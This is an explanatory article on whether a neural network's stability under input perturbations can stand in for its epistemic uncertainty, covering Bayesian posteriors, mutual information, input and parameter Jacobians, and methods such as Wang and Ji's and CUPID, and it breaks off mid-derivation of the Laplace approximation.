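# Can a neural network's robustness to input changes measure its epistemic uncertainty?

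## Epistemic uncertainty, input changes and parameter changes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained network returns an output for every input of the right format, including inputs unlike any of the examples. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) gives the case of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, which still returns a value for a picture of a pizza. People who depend on such outputs would like each one to come with a second number that shows when it rests on too little data. An easy way to get one is to alter the input and see whether the output changes. If the output stays the same under large changes to the input, does that mean the network has learned enough about inputs of this kind to be relied on?

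### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of predicting the next flip of a coin you have just been handed. You can't be sure of the outcome, partly because the flip is random. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and which more data of the same kind would not remove. You also don't know whether the coin is fair, though after a thousand flips you would have little doubt left. This second kind is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and could be reduced with more data.

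The words "of the same kind" matter because the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the set-up, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. For example, two classes may overlap when a classifier receives one measurement per case but separate cleanly when it receives a second. The second measurement then removes uncertainty that no amount of the old data could remove.

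Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also call for different remedies. *CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026), which presents a method for estimating both on an already trained network, gives the example of screening eye photographs for diabetic damage. High aleatoric uncertainty may mean the photograph is blurred and the clinic can retake it, while high epistemic uncertainty suggests a pattern that the training data covered poorly, which calls for a specialist or more data.

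### Disagreement among plausible parameters

Limited knowledge leaves a neural network's parameters uncertain, because many settings may fit a finite training set about equally well. Bayesian statistics describes this uncertainty with a parameter posterior, $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, which is the probability distribution over parameter values $\theta$ given the training data $\mathcal{D}$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior (how plausible each setting was before any data) times the probability that the setting gives to the data. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains that a wide posterior indicates too few training examples.

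To predict the output $y$ for a new input $x$, a Bayesian computes the prediction under every plausible setting and averages them, weighting each by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta.$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size, so practitioners draw a few parameter settings from an approximate posterior, or train a few networks separately (an ensemble), and average their predictions.

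Disagreement among the settings at $x$ measures epistemic uncertainty because it indicates uncertainty that more data could resolve. If the training data determine the right output at $x$, every setting that fits the data gives roughly that output, however much the settings disagree at other inputs. If the data don't determine it, plausible settings can give conflicting outputs, and a labeled example near $x$ would rule some of them out.

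The usual formula for this disagreement is the mutual information between the output and the parameters:

$$I(y;\theta \mid x,\mathcal{D}) = H\big[p(y \mid x,\mathcal{D})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})}\Big[H\big[p(y \mid x,\theta)\big]\Big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for two equally likely outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty equals total uncertainty (the entropy of the averaged prediction) minus aleatoric uncertainty (the average entropy of the separate predictions). Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, write the same quantity as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each plausible setting's prediction and the averaged prediction. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

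To see how the subtraction works, suppose the coin comes from a box in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Before the first flip, the averaged prediction is 50% heads, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. A flip of either type of coin has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is epistemic. It falls toward zero as a few flips reveal which type of coin it is, while the 0.47 bits remain. A coin known to be fair also gives a prediction of 50% heads and a total of 1 bit, but all of that uncertainty is aleatoric.

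Mutual information is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, but it has known weaknesses. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that with finite data it only estimates how much unlimited new data would reduce uncertainty, and that the estimate can be far off. It also depends on the model being a sensible one. *Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) stresses that disagreement covers only the hypotheses in the collection, so the measure is low if every member of an ensemble extrapolates to the same wrong answer. For an ensemble of $M$ equally weighted networks, it cannot exceed $\log M$, which is about 2.3 bits for five networks. The paper also tested five networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, on a mixture of those photographs and pictures of house numbers. The house numbers did not score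 systematically higher on epistemic uncertainty, although one would expect them to, because they are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they come from a different source than the training data. An input-based method that matched the mutual information perfectly would have the same failure.

### Two Jacobians

Write the network as $f(x,\theta)$, a function of its input and its parameters together. Either argument can change a little, and a matrix of first derivatives describes the effect of each. The input Jacobian, $J_x = \partial f/\partial x$, has one row for each output and one column for each input value, and each entry gives the rate at which that output moves as that input value rises. The parameter Jacobian, $J_\theta = \partial f/\partial\theta$, does the same with one column for each parameter. Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural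 network models*, combine them in a single first-order approximation, which replaces the function near a point by its value there plus a linear term:

$$f(x+\Delta x,\ \theta+\Delta\theta) \approx f(x,\theta) + J_x\,\Delta x + J_\theta\,\Delta\theta.$$

Setting $\Delta\theta$ to zero gives the approximation in $x$ alone, and setting $\Delta x$ to zero gives the one in $\theta$ alone. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) explains that the larger the entries of $J_x$, the less stable the output is under input changes. The same reasoning applies to $J_\theta$ and parameter changes.

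The input Jacobian and the parameter Jacobian can be very different at the same point. For example, the one-parameter network $f(x,\theta)=\theta x$ with $\theta = 0.01$ and $x = 100$ has an output of 1, an input Jacobian of 0.01 and a parameter Jacobian of 100. Adding 0.1 to the input changes the output by 0.001, whereas adding 0.1 to the parameter changes it by 10. In addition, the experimenter picks the size of $\Delta x$, while the plausible values of $\Delta\theta$ depend on the posterior, which narrows as data accumulate. Measuring epistemic uncertainty with input changes therefore requires an argument that links them to parameter changes.

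### Three things to measure on the input side

Papers often use "robustness" or "sensitivity" for any of three quantities that are worth keeping apart.

Perturbation spread is how much a network's output varies when random noise of a fixed size is added to its input. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) use such noise to build a robustness measure that needs no access to the inside of the network. In *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019) use the variance of the outputs as an uncertainty score, both for noise and for other mild disturbances. For a network that sharpens low-resolution images, they rotate and flip the input to get up to eight versions, run the network on each, undo the rotations and flips, and take the variance at every pixel.

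The robust radius is the largest distance within which every input change keeps the output within a set tolerance, or keeps the predicted class the same. The idea is old in statistical learning. Training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, means placing that boundary as far from the training examples as possible. For modern neural networks, the radius appears mostly in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered by a small amount to change a classifier's answer. *RAT* (2025), a method for detecting misclassified inputs, uses the radius as a measure of confidence, on the intuition that an input close to a decision boundary deserves less confidence than one far from it. *RAT* reports that it beats other common confidence measures on many benchmarks. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026)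 derives an exact formula for the radius of a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $\alpha$, $|w^\top x + \alpha| / \lVert w\rVert$, but the radius is much harder to find for a deep network.

Then there is the size of the largest output-preserving change. An output-preserving change is a change to an input, or to an internal feature, that leaves the output within a set tolerance $\delta$, and Xu and Fan look for the biggest one:

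$$\max_{\Delta x}\ \lVert\Delta x\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert f(x+\Delta x,\theta)-f(x,\theta)\rVert \le \delta.$$

In part of their analysis, they interpret a large value as a sign of low epistemic uncertainty around $x$, so they effectively answer yes to the opening question.

Perturbation spread thus measures the effect of typical noise, the robust radius measures the effect of the worst small change, and the largest output-preserving change measures how large the most harmless change can be. These three measures can differ even for a function of two inputs. Suppose $f(x_1,x_2)=10x_1$, both inputs range from −50 to 50, the starting point is (0, 0), and the output may change by at most 1.

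| Quantity | How to get it | Value at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation spread | Add noise with standard deviation 0.05 to each input; take the standard deviation of the output | 0.5 |
| Robust radius | Move along $x_1$, the direction that changes the output fastest, until the output has moved by 1 | 0.1 |
| Largest output-preserving change | Move along $x_2$, which has no effect on the output, to the end of its range | 50 |

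This output is fragile as measured by the radius but extremely stable as measured by the last row. The value of 50 reflects the permitted range of $x_2$, and without limits on $x_2$ it would be infinite. We also can't tell from this value why the function ignores $x_2$. The input may be irrelevant to the task, or it may never have varied in the training data, and the value would be 50 in both cases.

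In this linear example the spread and the radius carry the same information, because both depend only on how steep the function is. They can differ when the function is curved. For example, a function could equal 1 inside a disc of radius 0.01, centered 0.11 away from the starting point, and 0 everywhere else. With a tolerance of one half, the robust radius is still 0.1, the distance to the edge of the disc. But the same noise lands in the disc only about twice in a thousand tries, so the spread drops from 0.5 to about 0.04. Testing with random noise would probably miss the disc, while a deliberate search might find it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that the worst change within a given distance alters the output at least as often as a random one does.

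Researchers mostly compare scores like these using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The positive cases may be wrong answers or out-of-distribution inputs, depending on the test. If two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two right answers have 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer ranks higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. A high AUROC shows that the score is useful for that sorting task, but not that it measures epistemic uncertainty, because a score that tracked only noise in the data could also pick out many of the wrong answers.

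### Why anyone wants a substitute

Estimating epistemic uncertainty directly from the posterior takes a lot of computation and memory. Even a simple bell-shaped (Gaussian) posterior over ten million parameters needs about fifty trillion distinct numbers if it tracks how every pair of parameters varies together. Cruder posteriors need less, but Miani argues that overly simple ones have little or no advantage over an ordinary network with fixed parameters. Ensembles avoid the posterior but require training several networks from scratch.

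Users often can't estimate uncertainty about a network's parameters directly. Mi and colleagues consider networks that someone else has trained and released, where users may only be able to submit inputs and read outputs, and may not have the training data. Without that data, they can't compute a posterior over the parameters. Wang and Ji note that even the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the parameters of an already trained network, needs the training data. Changing the input requires only the network and some extra runs.

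Researchers take three positions on whether input changes can measure epistemic uncertainty. Wang and Ji, and later Xu and Fan, argue that they can be used to estimate it, because a small input change can reproduce the effect of a small parameter change. Adams and Venturi treat uncertain inputs and uncertain parameters as distinct sources of uncertainty, each acting through its own Jacobian. On that view, a test that changes only the input doesn't measure the uncertainty from the parameters. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) treats robustness as a separate measure of how much epistemic uncertainty a prediction could bear before it changed, regardless of how much there actually is.

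## The case for reading parameter uncertainty from input changes

If a classifier's training data include thousands of photographs much like the one it now receives, training has constrained the output for this photograph and for many slightly different ones, so a little noise should make little difference. If the training data include nothing similar, training has not constrained the output at or near this photograph, and the function may be steep or irregular there. Wang and Ji start from this intuition, arguing that a network with limited knowledge about an input probably has limited knowledge about its neighbors too, so a slight change to the input might change the prediction noticeably.

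This intuition doesn't involve the parameter posterior. Mi and colleagues argued earlier that output variance is linked to prediction error. Wang and Ji then proposed a link to the posterior, and Xu and Fan built a trainable method on that link.

### Output variance and prediction error

Mi and colleagues require the perturbations behind their variance score to be tolerable, meaning that they don't reduce the network's accuracy much. They rotate and flip the input. When they have access to the values inside the network, they also add Gaussian noise at one intermediate layer or apply dropout there, which sets randomly chosen values to zero. Neither method requires retraining, and the original network still makes the prediction.

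The task determines which input changes are tolerable. A network that sharpens photographs can cope with an image rotated by 90 degrees. A network that estimates the distance to each part of a room relies heavily on which way is up, so Mi and colleagues only flip the image horizontally for that task. If they rotated it, the variance would partly reflect the room's unusual orientation.

Why should the variance indicate anything about error? The 2019 preprint by Mi and colleagues answers with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can land far from its mean. Let $Z$ be the output under a random perturbation, $Y$ the right answer, and $C = |\mathbb{E}[Z]-Y|$ the error of the average perturbed output. For any margin $t$ larger than $C$,

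$$P\big(|Z-Y|\ge t\big)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{Var}[Z]}{(t-C)^2}.$$

For example, with a variance of 0.01 and $C=0.1$, at most 4% of perturbed outputs miss the right answer by 0.6 or more. But computing $C$ requires the right answer, so in practice Mi and colleagues use the variance alone. This works best when $C$ is small, which is why they require tolerable perturbations. If the network gives the same wrong answer under every perturbation, the variance is zero but $C$ is large, and the inequality limits only the probability of errors larger than $C$.

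In the version published in 2022, Mi and colleagues instead derive a correlation between sensitivity and error. Write $Z_0$ for the output on the unaltered input, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the perturbed outputs, and $e=|Z_0-Y|$ for the error. They assume that $Z_0$ looks like a random draw from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They also assume that $\mu$ misses the right answer by Gaussian noise whose standard deviation, $B$, is the same for every input, and that these two deviations are independent of each other and of $\sigma$. The gap between $Z_0$ and $Y$ then has variance $\sigma^2+B^2$, so inputs with a larger $\sigma$ have larger errors on average. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect rising straight-line relation and 0 for no linear relation, comes out as

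$$\rho(\sigma,e)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\lambda^2}{1-\frac{2}{\pi}\lambda^2}}\ \rho(\sigma,\sigma_B),\qquad \sigma_B=\sqrt{\sigma^2+B^2},\quad \lambda^2=\frac{(\mathbb{E}[\sigma_B])^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_B^2]}.$$

This correlation is never negative, and it can't exceed $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, because even a correct standard deviation doesn't determine the error on any single draw. It also falls as $B$ grows. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 for half of the inputs and 3 for the other half. The correlation is then 0.51 if $B$ is 0 and 0.19 if $B$ is 3. Sensitivity therefore predicts error better when the perturbed outputs are right on average. Mi and colleagues found that perturbations worked well when they reduced the network's performance by less than 20%. They report that their assumptions hold "to some degree" in practice, and they limit the method to well-trained networks, since it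 can't work on one whose predictions are random.

Noisy data also cause prediction errors, so prediction error doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty alone. Mi and colleagues accept this and present the variance as an estimate of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. An argument about epistemic uncertainty in particular has to involve the network's parameters.

### From parameter noise to input noise

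Wang and Ji want to measure the uncertainty of one network that somebody has already trained. For this they adapt a quantity from Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, who illustrate it with an epidemic. A forecaster has picked an infection rate from early data and wants to know how far the forecasts would differ under other rates that the data also allow. The comparison is with the forecast already in use, whereas mutual information compares each plausible forecast with the average of them all. With $\theta^*$ for the trained parameters, Wang and Ji write

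$$U_e(x)=\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\big\|\,p(y\mid x,\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

Schweighofer and colleagues put the two predictions in the opposite order, which gives different numbers because the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence isn't symmetric. Either way, the result is zero when every plausible setting agrees with the trained network.

$U_e$ equals the mutual information plus the KL divergence between the averaged prediction and the trained network's prediction, so it is never smaller than the mutual information. For the coin from the mixed box, the mutual information before any flips is 0.53 bits. If the network already predicts 90% heads, $U_e$ is 1.27 bits. The extra 0.74 bits come from predicting for one type of coin before any flips give evidence of which type it is.

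If we write each plausible setting as $\theta^*+\Delta\theta$, then $U_e$ is the average effect of perturbing the trained parameters by amounts drawn from the posterior. To compute it from input changes, Wang and Ji need to replace the unknown posterior with something simple and then replace the parameter perturbations with input perturbations.

**Proposition 3.1** deals with the posterior. As the number of training examples $|\mathcal{D}|$ goes to infinity, Wang and Ji state, small Gaussian noise around the trained parameters becomes an accurate approximation of the posterior:

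$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\approx\mathcal{N}(\theta^*,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \sigma\to 0.$$

Wang and Ji's proof uses the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, by which the posterior, under mild conditions, approaches a Gaussian centered on $\theta^*$ with covariance $|\mathcal{D}|^{-1}I(\theta^*)^{-1}$. Here $I(\theta^*)$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much one example reveals about each parameter. The posterior covariance shrinks to zero as data accumulate, and the noise covariance $\sigma^2 I$ shrinks to zero as $\sigma$ does, so they conclude that the second can replace the first. Anyone with the trained network could then approximate the posterior without seeing the training data, by adding small random noise to the parameters, independently and with the same variance for each.

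Wang and Ji concede that these assumptions are "generally hard to achieve," but argue that they needn't hold strictly when the dataset is large enough and training uses data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the examples. For finite data, their Proposition 3.2 bounds the total variation distance between the posterior and the Gaussian noise, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same event. For a network with $d$ parameters, the bound contains terms proportional to $d^2/|\mathcal{D}|$ and $d/\sqrt{|\mathcal{D}|}$, plus a term for how badly equal-sized noise matches the posterior's Gaussian approximation. They take this to imply good convergence when $|\mathcal{D}|$ is much larger than $d^2$. For a network with ten million parameters, $d^2$ is a hundred trillion, which is far more than the number of examples in any image collection.

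**Proposition 3.3** exchanges parameter changes for input changes. For any small $\Delta\theta$, Wang and Ji state, there is a small $\Delta x$ such that

$$f(x,\theta+\Delta\theta)=f(x+\Delta x,\theta).$$

Wang and Ji prove this with first-order approximations of both sides. The two outputs match if $J_x\Delta x=J_\theta\Delta\theta$, so they need to solve this equation for $\Delta x$. A small color photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input values and the classifier has ten outputs, so there are ten equations with 3,072 unknowns. A solution exists whenever the rows of $J_x$ are linearly independent, and Wang and Ji expect that they usually are. There are usually infinitely many solutions, and they acknowledge that $\Delta x$ may not be unique.

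In the one-parameter network $f(x,\theta)=\theta x$, a change to the input can have the same effect on the output as a change to the parameter. With $\theta=0.01$ and $x=100$, raising the parameter by 0.001 lifts the output from 1 to 1.1, and so does raising the input by 10. The input change that matches a given parameter change depends on the output's Jacobians with respect to both the input and the parameter, so it differs from one input to the next.

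In the other direction, Wang and Ji show that a change to the first layer's parameters can reproduce any small input change. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input values by weights and adds up the results. If $\theta_{kj}$ is the weight from input value $x_k$ to unit $j$, then the weight change only has to satisfy

$$\Delta\theta_{kj}\,x_k=\theta_{kj}\,\Delta x_k.$$

Raising an input value by 10% has the same effect as raising every weight attached to it by 10%. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and receives the inputs 4 and 5, so its weighted sum is 3. Raising the first input to 4.4 changes the sum to 3.8, and so does raising the first weight to 2.2 instead. The later layers receive the same values in both cases, so they return the same outputs.

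Wang and Ji combine the two propositions by replacing $\Delta\theta$ with $\Delta x$ inside the average. For small changes the relation between the two is linear, and a linear function of Gaussian noise is also Gaussian, so they draw $\Delta x$ from a Gaussian too. They use noise of the same size on every input value, which is a further approximation, since a linear function can stretch noise more in some directions than in others. The result is a score that requires nothing but the trained network:

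$$U_e(x)\approx\mathbb{E}_{\Delta x\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x+\Delta x,\theta^*)\,\big\|\,p(y\mid x,\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

This is a perturbation spread, measured by KL divergence instead of standard deviation. To compute it, Wang and Ji make 100 noisy copies of the input, compare the prediction for each copy with the original prediction, and average the differences. The argument applies only to small perturbations but doesn't determine $\sigma$, so they tune it. For CIFAR-10, they chose a standard deviation of 0.008 for both the input noise and the parameter noise. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and for which they used a much deeper network, they chose 0.02 for the input noise and 0.0003 for the parameter noise.

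If input noise can stand in for parameter noise, it has practical advantages beyond saving computation. Wang and Ji point out that it is hard to find effective perturbations among millions of parameters, or to understand how they act, whereas anyone can look at a perturbed image. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, make a similar substitution in language models, calling stability under input changes a "high-fidelity proxy for parameter stability."

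### Parameter gradients at familiar inputs

Wang and Ji also base an argument on the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, which measures how strongly the output responds to tiny parameter changes. They interpret this gradient as the adjustment the network would need to represent the input better, so it should be near zero for inputs the network already represents well and larger for unfamiliar ones.

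**Proposition 3.4** makes this precise for an input $x$ with unlimited training data around it and a network flexible enough to fit them. Taking $f$ to be the log-probability of the label, Wang and Ji state that

$$\frac{\partial f(x,\theta^*)}{\partial\theta^*}=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\partial f(x+\Delta x,\theta^*)}{\partial\theta^*}=0$$

for every $x+\Delta x$ in a small neighborhood of $x$. Training has found the parameters that make the labels in this neighborhood most probable, so the gradients of the log-probabilities there must sum to zero. Wang and Ji then approximate each neighbor's gradient by the gradient at $x$ plus a term proportional to $\Delta x$. Since the neighbors lie evenly on all sides of $x$, these extra terms cancel. What remains is the gradient at $x$ multiplied by the number of examples, and if that is zero, the gradient at $x$ is zero as well.

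The proof also assumes that all the neighbors share one label. In a standard classifier, the derivative of a label's log-probability with respect to its raw score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the label's predicted probability. If every neighbor has the same label, training can push $p$ toward 1 and the gradient toward 0. Where similar inputs have conflicting labels, a well-fitted classifier keeps $p$ below 1. At a probability of 60%, for example, the derivative is still 0.4. The proposition therefore doesn't cover inputs with high aleatoric uncertainty.

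**Proposition 3.5** connects the gradients to perturbations. For small parameter changes and a classifier with $K$ classes,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Delta\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,\theta^*)\,\big\|\,p(y\mid x,\theta^*+\Delta\theta)\big)\Big]\ \le\ \sum_{c=1}^{K}p(c\mid x,\theta^*)\left\lVert\frac{\partial\log p(c\mid x,\theta^*)}{\partial\theta^*}\right\rVert\ \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\big].$$

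The left side is the average effect of parameter noise on the prediction. The right side is the size of the parameter gradient, averaged over classes weighted by their predicted probabilities, times the average size of the noise. Since the noise doesn't depend on $x$, a small average gradient guarantees a small perturbation score, but a large one doesn't guarantee a large score. The KL divergence here has its two predictions in the opposite order from $U_e$, but Wang and Ji regard both orders as valid measures of uncertainty.

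The method that Wang and Ji recommend computes parameter gradients for each class, gives more weight to the deeper layers, and averages over noisy copies of the input to smooth out erratic gradients. It therefore requires access to the network's parameters. The score based on input noise alone doesn't need this access, but they include it in their experiments only as a comparison method. So although their propositions support measuring epistemic uncertainty with input noise alone, their preferred method measures it from parameter gradients and uses the noise as an aid.

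### Training a module to find output-preserving changes

Xu and Fan train a small extra network, CUPID, to find one particular change, whereas random noise spreads over all directions around an input. They insert CUPID at a chosen layer of a trained network, whose parameters stay fixed. The part of the network before this layer, $B$, maps the input $x$ to an internal feature $m=B(x)$, and the part after it, $F$, maps $m$ to the output $\hat y=F(m)$. CUPID takes $m$ and returns an altered feature $m'$, which passes through $F$ to give a second output $\hat y'=F(m')$.

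During training, the module has to move the feature as far as possible while keeping the output the same. Xu and Fan write this as a loss to minimize over $N$ training examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{epis}}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\lVert\hat y_n-\hat y_n'\rVert_1-\lambda_1\lVert m_n'-m_n\rVert_1\Big].$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences across all values. The first term penalizes a change in the output, and the second rewards a change in the feature. The constant $\lambda_1$ sets the trade-off, and Xu and Fan use 0.01 for medical images, 0.001 for a table of forest data and 0.0001 for sharpening photographs. At 0.01, moving the feature by a total of 30 lowers the loss as long as the output changes by less than 0.3. The loss doesn't involve the correct labels, because it compares the network's output only with another output of the same network.

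The formula puts no limit on the feature change. A classifier's outputs are probabilities, and two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in this norm. With $\lambda_1=0.01$, a feature change larger than 200 therefore makes the loss negative regardless of the output. To avoid such useless solutions, Xu and Fan start training with a module that returns the feature almost unchanged.

A second branch of the module estimates aleatoric uncertainty by predicting a variance for each input. Its loss is lowest when the predicted variance matches the squared error, so this branch does need labels. Xu and Fan train both branches together.

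Once training is over, the module produces its altered feature for a new input in one pass. It would be natural to expect the size of the feature change to be the epistemic score, since the module has learned to make that change large. But Xu and Fan use the change in output that is left over:

$$U_{\text{epis}}(x)=\lVert F(m)-F(m')\rVert_1.$$

On their conference poster, Xu and Fan likewise describe the epistemic score as the difference between the original and perturbed outputs. Suppose CUPID moves one photograph's feature by 40, and the class probabilities go from 90% and 10% to 88% and 12%. It moves another photograph's feature by 25, and the probabilities go from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%. The scores are 0.04 and 0.6, so the second photograph counts as far more uncertain even though its feature moved less.

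One interpretation of this choice is that the module has learned from the training data which feature changes leave the output unchanged. The changes it makes to familiar inputs should therefore have little effect on the output, but what it learned may not hold for unfamiliar inputs, and a large discrepancy would reveal that.

Xu and Fan give their own interpretation through a first-order approximation. With $J_F$ for the matrix of first derivatives of $F$ with respect to the feature,

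$$U_{\text{epis}}(x)\approx\lVert J_F\,(m'-m)\rVert_1,$$

which they summarize as "Sensitivity × Deviation." Sensitivity is how strongly the output responds to feature changes, and deviation is how far the module moved the feature. They expect high sensitivity for familiar inputs that the network misclassifies and unusually large deviation for out-of-distribution inputs, so the score should pick up both.

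The slogan leaves out the direction of the change, which can matter more than its size. For the function $f(x_1,x_2)=10x_1$, even a small change in $x_1$ affects the output more than a large change in $x_2$. The score depends on how much of the deviation lies along directions that affect the output, and the module's training pushes the deviation toward directions that don't.

### The propositions behind CUPID

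Xu and Fan justify the epistemic score by extending the propositions of Wang and Ji. They accept the Gaussian approximation of the posterior as a reason to study perturbations around the trained parameters, but replace random perturbations with $\Delta x^*$, the largest input change that keeps the output within a tolerance $\delta$ of its original value.

Their Proposition 1 states that some parameter change has the same effect on the output as this input change:

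$$f(x+\Delta x^*,\theta^*)=f(x,\theta^*+\Delta\theta).$$

Since $\Delta x^*$ barely alters the output, the first-order approximation gives $J_x\Delta x^*\approx0$. The matching parameter change must then satisfy $J_\theta\Delta\theta\approx0$, so it lies in the null space of $J_\theta$, the set of parameter changes with no first-order effect on the output. There are many such changes because a network has far more parameters than outputs.

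To construct one, Xu and Fan rescale the first layer's weights in the same way as Wang and Ji:

$$\Delta\theta_{kj}=\theta_{kj}\,\frac{\Delta x_k^*}{x_k}.$$

The formula requires every input value $x_k$ to be nonzero. When this condition holds, the rescaled network given $x$ produces the same values at every layer as the original network given the altered input. The match holds even for large input changes, but only at $x$. The proposition doesn't require the rescaled network to fit the training data. Xu and Fan conclude that the deviation can act as a deterministic, input-specific proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

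We can also search for the largest output-preserving change inside the network, with the feature $m$ in place of $x$ and $F$ in place of $f$. CUPID's training loss is a looser version of this search that penalizes output changes instead of forbidding those above $\delta$. It trains one module to handle all inputs, which avoids solving a separate problem for each.

Proposition 2 concerns parameter gradients. If $x$ resembles the training data and the network is well trained, Xu and Fan state, then

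$$\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta^*)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert\nabla_\theta f(x+\Delta x^*,\theta^*)\rVert\to0,$$

with the second gradient approaching zero as the tolerance $\delta$ shrinks. Wang and Ji had claimed vanishing gradients only in a small neighborhood of a familiar input. Xu and Fan extend the claim to the far end of the largest output-preserving change, which may be a long way off.

Inputs that share an output form a contour, like the line on a map that joins places at the same height, and $\Delta x^*$ leads from $x$ to a distant point on it. Because the function is smooth and the output has hardly changed, Xu and Fan infer that the parameter gradient has hardly changed either, so small parameter changes would still have almost no effect on the output at the far point. They take a large $\Delta x^*$ as evidence that the network is "epistemically confident" around $x$, even though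 a large deviation counts toward uncertainty in their product of sensitivity and deviation.

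## The case for measuring parameter uncertainty separately

Wang and Ji, and later Xu and Fan, use an input change in place of a parameter change. An older line of work keeps both changes and adds their effects. An output can be wrong because an instrument measured the input inaccurately or because the training data left the parameters uncertain, and a more accurate instrument would not reduce the uncertainty in the parameters.

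### Two terms in one sum

Suppose the recorded input $x$ is off by a random error $\Delta x$ and the trained parameters $\theta^*$ are off by $\Delta\theta$, where both errors are zero on average. To first order, they move the output by $J_x\Delta x+J_\theta\Delta\theta$. The output's covariance matrix $\Sigma_y$, which has the variance of each output on its diagonal, is the average of this movement times its own transpose. Adams and Venturi multiply it out:

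$$\Sigma_y\approx J_x\Sigma_xJ_x^\top+J_\theta\Sigma_\theta J_\theta^\top+J_x\Sigma_{x\theta}J_\theta^\top+J_\theta\Sigma_{\theta x}J_x^\top.$$

The last two terms depend on the covariance between the input error and the parameter error. If the errors are independent, these terms are zero and

$$\Sigma_y\approx J_x\Sigma_xJ_x^\top+J_\theta\Sigma_\theta J_\theta^\top.$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the input errors, and it comes from the measurement process. An engineer might take it from an instrument's specification or estimate it from repeated measurements of the same thing. $\Sigma_\theta$ is the covariance of the parameter posterior, so it comes from the training data.

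Take the one-parameter network $f(x,\theta)=\theta x$ again, now with $\theta^*=2$ and $x=3$. Let the standard deviation be 0.1 for the input error and 0.05 for the parameter error. Since $J_x=2$ and $J_\theta=3$, the output variance is $4\times0.01+9\times0.0025=0.04+0.0225=0.0625$, a standard deviation of 0.25. An instrument twice as precise would reduce only the first term, to 0.01, while four times as much training data would reduce only the second, to about 0.006.

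Wang and Ji's test adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every input value. To first order, this causes an output variance of $\sigma^2J_xJ_x^\top$, which is the first term with a $\Sigma_x$ chosen by the experimenter. It doesn't contain $\Sigma_\theta$. If the extra training data merely confirm the existing fit, $\theta^*$ and $J_x$ both stay at 2 and the noise score doesn't change, even though the variance from the parameter has fallen by three quarters. Even if each small parameter change has a matching input change, as Wang and Ji argue, noise with a single $\sigma$ for the whole dataset doesn't track how the effect of $\Sigma_\theta$ varies between inputs.

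### From MacKay's error bars to noisy inputs

The parameter term came first. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) put error bars on both the parameters and outputs of a neural network. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) credits his work of this period with bringing the Laplace approximation to neural networks.

The approximation starts from the training loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, which a Bayesian can interpret as the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a bowl:

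$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)\approx\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*).$$

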